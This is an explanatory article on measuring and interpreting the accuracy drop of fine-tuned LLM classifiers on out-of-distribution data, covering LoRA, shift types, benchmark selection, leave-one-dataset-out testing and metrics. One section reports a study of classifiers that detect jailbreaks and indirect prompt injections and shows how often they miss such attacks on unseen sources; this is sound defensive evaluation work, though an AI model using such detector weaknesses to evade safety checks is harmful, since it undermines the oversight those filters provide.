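# Fine-tuned LLM classifiers outside their training distribution: how to measure, explain and reduce the loss of accuracy

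## What a fine-tuned LLM classifier is and what it means to leave its training distribution

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or positive or negative for a review. A common way to build one is to take a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict words, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the result is a fine-tuned LLM classifier.

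Such classifiers tend to do very well on new examples from the source of their training data, and sometimes far worse on examples from other sources. Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) report an example in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*. After training on Amazon product reviews, Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly classified the sentiment of 97.15% of the Amazon reviews in the test set but only 39.21% of the texts in SemEval, a sentiment dataset from another source.

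That pair of numbers measures how much lower a classifier scores outside its training distribution than within it. To find out whether fine-tuning made Llama 2 better or worse on SemEval, we need to compare it separately with the same model without fine-tuning, because a classifier can lose many points between one dataset and another and still beat its untuned version on both.

### Two ways to get a label out of a language model

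A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer then computes a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In a model that generates text, a final layer turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to select the next token.

One way to build a classifier is to put a new output layer on top of a model's hidden states. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) did this in *BERT*, using the Google model of the same name. They placed a special classification token in front of every input and used that token's final hidden state, a vector C of H numbers, as a summary of the whole text. The new layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the K labels. Multiplying C by W gives K scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of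 the correct label. The method adds only W to the model, which for two labels and the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 entries, means 1,536 new numbers on top of 110 million existing ones.

In BERT, each token's hidden state can draw on the text both before and after it, so even the first token can carry information about the whole text. In Llama, Mistral and most other current LLMs, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can carry information about the whole text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, therefore follow BERT's method except that they take the last token's hidden state s(x) and compute the scores as z(x) = Ws(x) + b, where b adds a constant for each label.

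The alternative keeps the model's original output layer and trains the model to write the label as a word. Each training example is a prompt containing an instruction and the text, followed by the correct answer, and the training loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, built phishing filters this way from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Mistral model. They prompted each model to answer with the single word "SPAM" or "LEGIT", used a script to check which word the output began with, and counted an output that began with neither as an error. *VRLLM* (2026), which applies a small Llama model to table rows written out as text, skips the generation step and directly reads the model's scores for its two label tokens, 0 and 1.

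Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two designs on patent classification and found no statistically significant difference in their main comparisons. The test patents came from the same collections as the training patents, so this result is weak evidence about which design is more accurate on data from other sources. The choice of design does affect testing, because an added output layer needs access to the model's hidden states, which is why *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used one only on open-weight models. Such a layer can return only its K labels, whatever the input, whereas a model that writes its answer may produce a word outside the list unless the software prevents it.

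Label words also make it easier to compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, because the same prompt works on both. Bobe and colleagues ran it before and after fine-tuning. A new output layer has arbitrary weights until it is trained, so the tester has to prompt the original model instead. The two systems then differ in how they produce a label as well as in fine-tuning.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

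With either design, developers can choose how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, developers must store a new copy of all 8 billion for each task.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector x to give an output vector h. Call one such matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a correction:

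h = W₀x + BAx

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r, the rank, is a small number such as 8 or 16. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model begins fine-tuning with its pretrained behaviour. In practice, BA is multiplied by a constant, α/r. After training, one can add the scaled product to W₀ and store the sum as a single matrix, so the classifier runs no slower than the original model.

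A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, so a model of several billion parameters fits on one ordinary graphics card during training. If the classifier has a new output layer, that layer trains alongside A and B.

A description of fine-tuning with LoRA needs more than the method's name, because the setup differs between studies. Bobe and colleagues attached the small matrices to two of the projections inside each attention layer, the part of the model that passes information between tokens. Yousefiramandi and Cooney attached them to all four projections and to the feed-forward layers. The rank and the learning rate (the size of each training step) also vary.

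*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which LoRA's smaller update kept the model closer to what it knew before. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes much of that advantage to the choice of learning rate, because with a lower one, full fine-tuning could match or surpass LoRA both in learning the new task and in retaining old abilities. Retaining old abilities is also different from correctly labelling reviews from another website.

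### What a held-out score measures

Before training, the developer usually shuffles the labelled examples and sets some aside. The model trains on the rest, and its accuracy on the examples set aside is the held-out score. This score is a sensible check against memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones.

But the training and test reviews come from the same collection, so they share the website, the years, the typical length, the annotators and the annotators' instructions. Suppose nearly every negative review in the collection mentions a refund. A classifier that does little more than look for the word "refund" will get a high held-out score, because the test reviews share this pattern. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*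 that systematic biases of this sort may inflate reported accuracies.

So the held-out score can be used to predict accuracy on more texts from the same collection. On texts from other sources, accuracy may be much lower, about the same, or occasionally higher because the other dataset happens to be easier.

Language researchers knew about the problem before BERT and were already adapting sentiment classifiers from one domain to another in the 2000s. It became pressing when held-out scores stopped being informative. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and models reached human-level scores on many such tasks within about a year, according to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Those scores left open whether the models understood language as well as people do. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation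 of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reviews the tests that followed. McCoy and colleagues (2019) wrote pairs of sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other, to detect models that treated shared words as agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on reviews of other kinds of products and restaurants, and Jin and colleagues (2020) replaced words in the input until the prediction changed. More recently, Song and colleagues and Bobe and colleagues have asked the same question about LLMs with billions of parameters, whose far larger pretraining might have been expected to settle it.

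### Three ways a distribution can change

A source of examples can be treated as a probability distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability that the next example from the source is text x with label y. A classifier's accuracy is then the probability that its output equals y when the pair comes from p. Another source has a different p, so the accuracy can change even though the model's weights stay the same.

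The distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y given x). The factor p(x) is how often each text occurs, and p(y given x) is how likely each label is for a given text. The same text can receive different labels because annotators disagree and texts leave out information. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore treats labels as probabilistic, whereas older theory often assumed exactly one correct label per text.

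Take an invented sentiment classifier, trained on reviews of kitchen appliances, with the labels positive and negative.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of texts, p(x), while the labelling stays the same. For example, the owner of the classifier might apply it to reviews of novels. Any annotator of the appliance reviews would have marked "I couldn't put it down" as positive, but people rarely write that about an appliance.

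The class frequencies, p(y), may change. Suppose 80% of the appliance reviews were positive, and the shop now runs the classifier on its complaints inbox, where only 20% of messages are. Messages in each class look like the old ones, so the classifier still gets 98% of positives and 80% of negatives right. Its overall accuracy nevertheless falls from 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4% on the reviews to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 80% = 83.6% on the inbox.

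Finally, the meaning of the labels, p(y given x), may change. The appliance dataset took its labels from star ratings and counted three stars or more as positive, so "Does the job" was usually labelled positive. A second dataset labels the same text negative because its annotators were told to mark a review positive only if the writer sounds pleased. No classifier that reads only the text can agree with both datasets. Hupkes and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on the product: "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Adding the product category to the input would resolve this case because the two inputs would then differ.

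Researchers name these changes inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in class frequencies and "concept shift" for a change in what the labels mean. Hupkes and colleagues call the second change "label shift".

The changes also overlap. If satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to write a neutral message such as "It arrived on Tuesday", that message would be positive 80% of the time among the appliance reviews and 20% of the time in the complaints inbox. The change in class frequencies has therefore altered p(y given x) for the unclear texts. Real changes of source usually combine all these changes. Reviews from another website differ in topic and in the share of complaints, and often somebody else labelled them under different rules.

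For a fine-tuned LLM, "out-of-distribution" normally means different from the labelled fine-tuning examples. The pretraining data may well have included similar or identical texts, and outsiders can't check this if the data is secret.

### Background change and semantic change

Shifts are also commonly classified by what changes in the text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which have the same probability whatever the label. Moving from IMDB film reviews to GoodReads book reviews is a background change, because "book" replaces "movie" while "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. Moving from formal to casual style is also a background change.

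Their main case of semantic change is new classes that were absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In terms of p(x, y), these labels had a frequency of zero in training. A classifier with a fixed output layer must get every such input wrong, however capable the underlying model is. In the "Does the job" example, by contrast, both datasets use the same two labels but apply them by different rules.

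The assumption that background and label are independent applies to the true distribution. It can fail in a particular training set, and a classifier can then learn to use style or topic as evidence for a label. Song and colleagues attribute much of the loss they measured to such background features. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of change often occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one.

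### New sources and deliberate alterations

The changes described so far can arise naturally, when a classifier is run on texts that other people wrote. A tester can also create a change deliberately by altering texts from the original test set, for example by swapping two letters so that "place" becomes "plcae", replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing whole sentences. The 2023 survey treats the altered texts as samples from a new distribution close to the old one, so both kinds of test fall under the same definition.

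A natural change of source resembles what the classifier will face in use, but the tester doesn't control what changes, so topic, style, class frequencies and labelling rules may all contribute to a fall in accuracy. When testers alter a text themselves, they can compare predictions on the original and altered versions and attribute any difference to the alteration, but some alterations produce sentences nobody would write.

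Testing a classifier on altered texts also assumes that the alteration hasn't changed the correct label. This is nearly always true for a single typo. The assumption is less reliable for automatic methods that search for an edit that flips the prediction. These methods can produce texts that a human reader would label differently from the original, according to the survey, so a prediction counted as an error may be correct.

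## Choosing test data from other sources

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses outside its training distribution, a tester needs labelled texts from other sources. The tester must decide which sources to use, how many to include, how much they should differ from the training data, and how to translate their labels into the classifier's own. Together, these decisions can change the result by tens of points for the same classifier.

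### Which sources

The best test data usually comes from the source the classifier will work on. If a shop wants to sort its complaints inbox, a few hundred of those messages, labelled under the shop's own rules, make a better test set than any public dataset.

Often nobody has labelled such texts, so the tester turns to public datasets instead. A score on a public dataset is an average over whatever its makers happened to collect. To see how much this matters, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, ran between 8 and 14 LLMs on each of four benchmarks and recomputed the averages with different weights on the test items. In one variant, they grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, and counted only one item from each group. Scores shifted by as much as 10%, and some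 models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

Those models were prompted with a few examples rather than fine-tuned, but the score is calculated the same way for a fine-tuned classifier. If a third of the test reviews are about restaurants, those reviews make up a third of the score, even if the classifier will never be used on restaurant reviews. It therefore helps to record, for each candidate source, who wrote the texts, when, about what and at what length, and who labelled them under which instructions. The tester can then pick the sources closest to the intended use. If the use is still unknown, the tester can reasonably choose several sources that differ from the training data in different ways.

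### How different: the selection procedure behind BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, surveyed earlier studies and concluded that many had used test data too easy to reveal much about robustness. In response they built BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one training dataset and three OOD test sets, which they selected in the following steps.

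They began by collecting candidate datasets for the task. For sentiment there were seven: Amazon, DSC, IMDb, Yelp, SST, SemEval and DynaSent.

They picked a large and varied training set for each task from the candidates. For sentiment they picked Amazon, whose reviews cover 29 product groups. For toxicity they picked Civil Comments, which covers six subtypes of toxicity and was the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples of each class.

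Next they removed test sets that shared a source with the training set or with each other. For example, the toxicity candidates HSOL and Implicit Hate both consisted of tweets, so they kept only Implicit Hate, which was harder because its toxicity was less explicit.

They then compared the texts using SimCSE, a model that turns each text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A dataset compared with itself scores 100, and a low score means two datasets contain different kinds of text. They normally dropped candidates that were very similar to the training set.

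Finally, they fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with about 740 million parameters, on the training set and tested it on every candidate dataset. They preferred the datasets on which its score dropped the most. The toxicity classifier scored 87.15% on its own test set and 80.43% on the Hate Speech dataset, which they discarded as the least challenging of the four that remained. It scored between 57.47% and 68.83% on the three they kept.

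Yuan and colleagues made exceptions to the similarity rule. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one text follows from another, the training set was MNLI. They kept WANLI despite its similarity of 85.23 to MNLI, reasoning that the two were similar because WANLI was built from MNLI. They removed SNLI, whose similarity was only 47.42. T5-large lost 26 points on WANLI and 2 on SNLI, so the final selection favoured the harder dataset over the less similar one.

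### The choice of test set decides the drop

The sentiment results show how much depends on this last step. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, T5-large scored 90.94% on held-out Amazon reviews. Yuan and colleagues then tested the same model on the six other candidates, with these results (a negative drop means that accuracy rose):

| Test set | Texts | Labels | Accuracy | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
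| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 2 | 95.63% | −4.69 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 92.69% | −1.75 |
| Yelp | Reviews from the Yelp website | 3 | 89.25% | 1.69 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 75.16% | 15.78 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 49.90% | 41.04 |
| DynaSent | Sentences collected to be hard for sentiment models | 3 | 47.38% | 43.56 |

A tester who used only IMDb would conclude that the classifier transfers without loss, while one who used only DynaSent would conclude that it barely works, since guessing among three equally common labels gives 33% accuracy. Song and colleagues' Llama 2 result also comes from one of the harder test sets, SemEval.

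BOSS uses SST, SemEval and DynaSent, on which accuracy drops by an average of 33 points. On the three datasets it leaves out, accuracy rises by an average of 1.6 points, and over all six the average drop is 16 points. A benchmark whose designers preferred large drops therefore can't be used to estimate the typical drop. The 16-point figure isn't necessarily typical either, because it covers only the sentiment datasets that happened to be available.

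BOSS is still useful for other purposes. If every classifier scores about 93% on a test set, it's hard to tell whether a new training method helps. A harder test set leaves more room for differences to show, and it can also reveal weaknesses before users encounter them. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists BOSS among the main OOD benchmarks for language models. But a 33-point average on BOSS measures performance on hard cases that were selected using T5-large, and different datasets may be hard for other models.

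*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs the training sets of the GLUE benchmark with 15 OOD datasets, mostly popular ones with matching labels, without requiring a large drop in accuracy. Its sentiment classifiers were trained on SST-2, a two-label version of SST. One of them, T5-large, scored 95.41% on SST-2 and 93.83% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart, a drop of 1.6 points.

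So the same model, on the same broad task, loses 1.6 points in one benchmark and 33 in another. Some of that difference depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A model trained on SST-2 loses little on Amazon and the other review sites, while one trained on Amazon loses 16 points on SST, although part of that larger loss is probably due to the neutral label, which only the second test includes.

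The direction of transfer matters in other tasks too. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports results on two collections of human and machine-written texts, PAN CLEF and COLING. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, was trained on PAN CLEF, and its F1 score fell from 96.94 on that dataset to 67.23 on COLING. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positives that the classifier finds.) Classifiers trained and tested on COLING reached only about 80, compared with more than 95 for those trained and tested on PAN CLEF, so COLING is probably the harder dataset whatever the training data. If both datasets have enough examples to train on, training on each and testing on the other helps show whether a low score comes from a hard test set or from poor transfer.

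### What similarity scores leave out

A similarity score can be computed without labels, but the BOSS figures suggest it may not reliably predict the drop in accuracy. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is (57.30 versus 36.67), yet the classifier lost 44 points on DynaSent and none on IMDb.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang and colleagues used two other measures. One is the share of words that two datasets have in common. The other, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), works on embeddings from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Let X and Y be samples from the two datasets, and let k(x, y) be a function that is larger when two embeddings are closer together. Then

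MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are different texts from X, and y and y′ are different texts from Y. If the datasets are alike, texts are about as close to texts from the other dataset as to those from their own, and the result is near zero. It grows as the datasets separate. Yang and colleagues report that larger distances went with larger losses across their tasks.

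These measures compare texts without using labels, so they can detect a change in p(x) but not a difference in how two groups of annotators would label the same text. They also aren't designed to detect whether someone selected the sentences for their difficulty, as happened with DynaSent. A tester can use a similarity score to notice that two supposedly different sources are nearly the same, but not as evidence of how hard a test is.

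Researchers also disagree about how different a test set must be from the training data to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). MNLI has a second test set drawn from other genres, and *GLUE-X* includes it as OOD data. Yuan and colleagues left it out of BOSS because they considered it too similar to the first test set.

### How many sources

Adding examples from one source makes the accuracy estimate for that source more precise, but doesn't show how accuracy varies between sources. With 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, the tester in the example above would have a very precise figure of about 93%, but couldn't tell from it that accuracy might be lower on tweets.

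Once each source has enough texts for a stable score, the number of sources matters more than the number of texts. BOSS has three OOD test sets per task, and *GLUE-X* has about two on average. Three is enough to show that accuracy varies but gives only a rough idea of how much. Reporting every source separately is better than giving only the average. On the three BOSS sentiment sets, for example, the average is 57%, but accuracy is 75% on one set and below 50% on the other two.

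### Translating labels into a common scheme

Datasets for the same task rarely use the same labels, so someone has to decide which labels correspond. For example, Amazon and Yelp reviews have one to five stars, SST sentences have a score between 0 and 1, and SemEval tweets are labeled positive, neutral or negative.

Yuan and colleagues kept only Amazon and Yelp reviews with one, three or five stars. They divided the SST scores into five equal ranges and dropped the second and fourth. This separates the three labels clearly, but it also makes the test data easier to classify than real reviews, which include mildly positive and mildly negative ones.

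Matching the labels took more judgement for toxicity. Yuan and colleagues used a dataset of tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" or "neither", and merged the first two labels into "toxic". In Civil Comments, they counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. Because these definitions differ, some of the errors that a classifier trained on Civil Comments makes on the tweets will be disagreements between the two label schemes.

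Sometimes one dataset's labels can't be mapped to another's. A natural language inference dataset with only the labels "entailed" and "not entailed" can't teach a model to tell neutral pairs from contradictory ones, so Yuan and colleagues ruled out two such datasets for training. In the table above, the IMDb and DSC test sets contain no neutral reviews, so the three-label classifier isn't tested on reviews that fall between praise and complaint. This probably helps explain why it scored higher on them than on Amazon.

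Converting a dataset can also change the task. CoLA, a training set for classifiers that judge whether a sentence is grammatical, contains linguists' judgements of single sentences. To test such classifiers on other data, Yang and colleagues filled in the blanks in questions from Chinese school English exams and labelled the sentences with wrong answers as unacceptable. One item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." T5-large's Matthews correlation, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 62.97 on CoLA to 26.30 on the new set. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few CoLA examples, scored only 58.98 on the new set, far below their average of about 80 over all the tasks. This suggests that the new labels don't follow quite the same rules as the old ones.

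Choosing test data also means choosing class frequencies. For sentiment and toxicity, Yuan and colleagues generally discarded examples from the larger classes until all classes were the same size as the smallest. Changes in class frequencies then don't contribute to the drop in score, which makes scores easier to compare across sources. However, the score no longer predicts overall accuracy on a source with unequal classes, such as one where 80% of messages are complaints.

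Fixing the mapping before looking at any accuracy results is safest, because a tester who tries several mappings can usually find one that gives a result they prefer. The tester can then label a small sample from the new source under the original rules to see how often the mapping is wrong.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer who has collected several datasets will usually want to train on all of them, which leaves none for an OOD test. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) is a way round this. Suppose there are K datasets, D₁ to D_K. For each dataset Dᵢ, the developer trains a classifier f₋ᵢ on all the others and tests it on Dᵢ:

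LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here M is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. The procedure gives K scores, each for a source the classifier didn't train on.

The usual alternative is cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles all the texts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every part contains texts from nearly every dataset, so the classifier is hardly ever tested on a new source.

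In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two procedures on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules (jailbreaks), and instructions hidden in an email or document that a model processes (indirect prompt injections). Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious.

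The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the classifier flags a prompt.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. This means the classifier ranked 0.4% of the malicious–benign pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO, 22 times as many. Three other models also scored above 0.99 in cross-validation and fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 under LODO. The smallest, Qwen 3.5 2B, lost the most.

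Fomin trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the language models' internal activations at the last token of the user's message, without changing the models' weights. The results are good evidence that cross-validation can greatly overstate performance on new sources, but we can't tell from them how large the gap would be after fine-tuning, which changes the activations.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on those with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on the safeguard dataset (from 97.9% to 96.7%), 16.6 points on the Enron emails (from 99.2% to 82.6%) and 25.4 points on jayavibhav (from 94.5% to 69.1%). The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small gaps may not mean much. Fomin also looked for features that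 identify a dataset rather than an attack, which could help explain the drop.

LODO still requires choosing sources carefully. Two of the 18 datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, used the same system prompt and secret password, so holding out one while training on the other would have been a weak test. Fomin merged them, which left 17. An audit also found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. These copies let the classifier train on part of the held-out dataset, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

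Two datasets can contain the same kind of text without sharing any texts. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin held out one of them at a time (LODO) and left the other in the training data, the classifier detected 71.1% of these requests. With both held out, it detected 44.6%. For indirect prompt injections, the same change made almost no difference (62.3% against 61.6%). Holding out a whole category is the better test if the classifier will be used on kinds of text that nobody has collected yet.

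A developer with only one dataset can train on some of its categories and test on another. *LOKI* (2025) describes a model for finding search queries that lead to scam websites, a task with no earlier datasets. Its developers trained on four categories of scam and tested on the fifth (shopping and fashion, for example), repeating this until they had tested on all five. Since one team collected and labelled all the queries, this tests a change of topic but not a change of label scheme.

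The main practical obstacle is compute, because LODO with 17 datasets means training 17 classifiers. Each takes minutes to train with logistic regression but much longer with an LLM. LoRA reduces the compute per run but not the number of runs. A developer who can't run them all could hold out only the few datasets that most resemble the intended use.

### Datasets that contain only one class

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both. Single-class datasets are common in security work, where one team collects attacks and another collects ordinary messages. They cause problems in training as well as in testing.

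In training, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. All the Enron emails are benign, so a classifier can lower its training error by learning that texts laid out like Enron emails are benign. This also raises its cross-validation score, because the test part contains more Enron emails. Fomin checked whether single-class datasets produced the whole effect by looking only at datasets with both classes, leaving out one that was 95% malicious, and still found a weighted gap of 12.5 points.

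Accuracy on a single-class dataset measures only one kind of error. If every example is malicious, accuracy is the share of attacks detected, so a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. A classifier that flags nothing also scores 100% if every example is benign.

Fomin also tested two publicly available classifiers, both fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a model in the BERT family. The one from Deepset flagged 99.8% of the harmful requests, so it would score very well on a test set of attacks alone, but it also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts. The one from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of the benign prompts, but it caught none of the harmful requests and just 8% of the indirect injections.

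AUC can't be computed on a single-class dataset because it compares members of two classes. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets. The pooled AUC mixes scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not share a scale, so part of the fall in AUC could come from pooling. Test sources that contain both classes avoid this problem. If none is available, a tester can pair an all-malicious source with a benign one of similar format and topic, and report the two error rates separately.

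### Test data that the model may have seen in pretraining

All these procedures keep the test data out of fine-tuning, but it may still have been in the pretraining data. Labeled copies of IMDb (2011), SST (2013) and the SemEval tweets (2016) have been on the web for years.

Researchers often have to assume that their test data is out-of-distribution for an LLM. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states this assumption for its two OOD benchmarks. In *GLUE-X*, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one example per label and measured 95.75% accuracy on SST-2 and 95.92% on the other review datasets. GPT-3.5 may handle unfamiliar reviews as well as familiar ones, or it may have seen both during pretraining. Yang and colleagues warn that they couldn't tell which.

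If the model's pretraining data included the OOD test set with its labels, accuracy on that set may be too high, making the drop look too small. If the pretraining data included only the original dataset, the held-out score may be inflated instead, making the drop look too large. Comparing the model with its untuned version doesn't rule out either problem, because both went through the same pretraining.

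The most reliable protection is to test on text the model can't have seen, either because it was written after the pretraining data was collected or because it has never been public. Newly written reviews also come from a later period than the training data, which adds another change to the test, but a classifier in use will face that change anyway. Labelling several hundred such texts takes a few days. If the classifier scores about the same on them as on an older public dataset of the same kind, there is less reason to worry that its score on the public dataset is inflated because the model had already seen the text.

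## Computing the drop and checking that it is real

To compute the loss of accuracy, subtract the classifier's accuracy on labelled texts from the new source from its accuracy on test texts from the original source. A drop of 20 points may mean that the classifier generalizes poorly to the new texts, but it can also come from a different mix of labels, a scoring script that fails to parse some answers, or chance variation between training runs.

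### Three ways to express the loss

Held-out texts from the training source are in-distribution (ID). The drop, in percentage points, is

drop = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

The relative drop expresses the same loss as a fraction of the original accuracy:

relative drop = 1 − OOD accuracy / ID accuracy

*PromptRobust* (2023) introduced this measure as the performance drop rate (PDR), because initial scores differ so much between tasks that raw drops may not be comparable.

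Neither formula allows for guessing. With K equally common labels, a random guess is right with probability c = 1/K, so a two-label classifier that scores 50% has learned nothing useful. The share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

above-chance share = (OOD accuracy − c) / (ID accuracy − c)

Here are two invented classifiers with two equally common labels:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop, in points | Relative drop | Above-chance share |
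|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 | 21.1% | 55.6% |
| B | 70% | 54% | 16 | 22.9% | 20.0% |

B has the smaller drop but the larger relative drop, and on the new data it is barely more accurate than a coin flip. In a real example, T5-large fell from 90.94% on Amazon reviews to 47.38% on DynaSent. The relative drop of 48% understates the loss, because with three labels the classifier kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy. It's best to print both accuracies alongside any summary, so that readers can compute the others.

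Published relative drops measured on altered instructions aren't comparable with those measured on altered inputs. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) reports relative drops of 0.192 for Llama 3 8B and 0.059 for Flan-T5 Large after changing the instruction in the prompt but not the texts to be classified. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) applies the same formula to altered inputs.

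Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the formula also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. If a tester computes the relative drop for each item and averages the values, a few large rises can dominate the result, and any item with an original score of zero causes a division by zero. Computing the relative drop once, from the accuracies on the whole dataset, largely avoids these problems.

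Ackerman and colleagues prefer Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √(new accuracy) − 2 arcsin √(old accuracy). It is always defined, and swapping the two accuracies changes only its sign. On this scale a fall from 100% to 80% equals a fall from 80% to 36%, because changes near 100% are easier to detect statistically. This makes h a reasonable guide to whether a change is detectable, but a poor one to how many extra mistakes users will see.

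### Comparing with the untuned model

Every report also needs the second comparison, with the untuned model on the same new texts:

gain from fine-tuning = OOD accuracy of the fine-tuned model − OOD accuracy of the untuned model

Suppose classifier A's untuned version scores 68% on the new texts. Then fine-tuning raised accuracy on them by 7 points, despite the 20-point drop. If the untuned version scores 82% instead, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on them by 7 points, and the drop is still 20 points.

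It is worth running the untuned model on the ID test set as well. If it scores 85% there and 68% on the new texts, it loses 17 points without having been fine-tuned on either source. Much of classifier A's drop would then probably come from harder texts or different labelling rules. (Researchers also compare a classifier's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would predict, a measure known as effective robustness.)

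The results of Bobe and colleagues show how comparing a fine-tuned model's scores across test sets can mislead without also comparing it with the untuned model. Their Llama model fine-tuned on Enron emails had a weighted F1 of 78.3 on Enron test emails. The version fine-tuned on all three of their email collections scored 66.5 on a mixture of the three, which they describe as a failure to generalise. But the untuned Llama scored 58.8 on that mixture, so fine-tuning still added almost 8 points. The mixture also wasn't strictly an OOD test, since the second version had trained on emails from every collection in it.

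The untuned model's score depends on its prompt, and a poorly written prompt makes fine-tuning look better than it is. A fair procedure is to choose the prompt using a few in-distribution examples and keep it for every test set.

### When the class frequencies differ

For a classifier with two labels, accuracy is an average of two rates, weighted by how common each class is, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) sets out:

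accuracy = p × recall on positives + (1 − p) × recall on negatives

Here p is the share of positives, and recall on a class is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier with 70% recall on positives and 97% recall on negatives has an accuracy of 94.3% on a dataset with 10% positives and 75.4% on one with 80%. The whole 18.9-point drop comes from the class frequencies, as it did with the complaints inbox.

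Other common measures behave differently on the same two datasets:

| Measure | 10% positives | 80% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Recall on positives | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Recall on negatives | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the two recalls) | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| F1 for positives | 71.1 | 82.0 |
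| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores for each class) | 84.0 | 71.6 |

F1 for positives rises by 11 points while accuracy falls by 19. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) reports that a change in class mix alone can even reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1.

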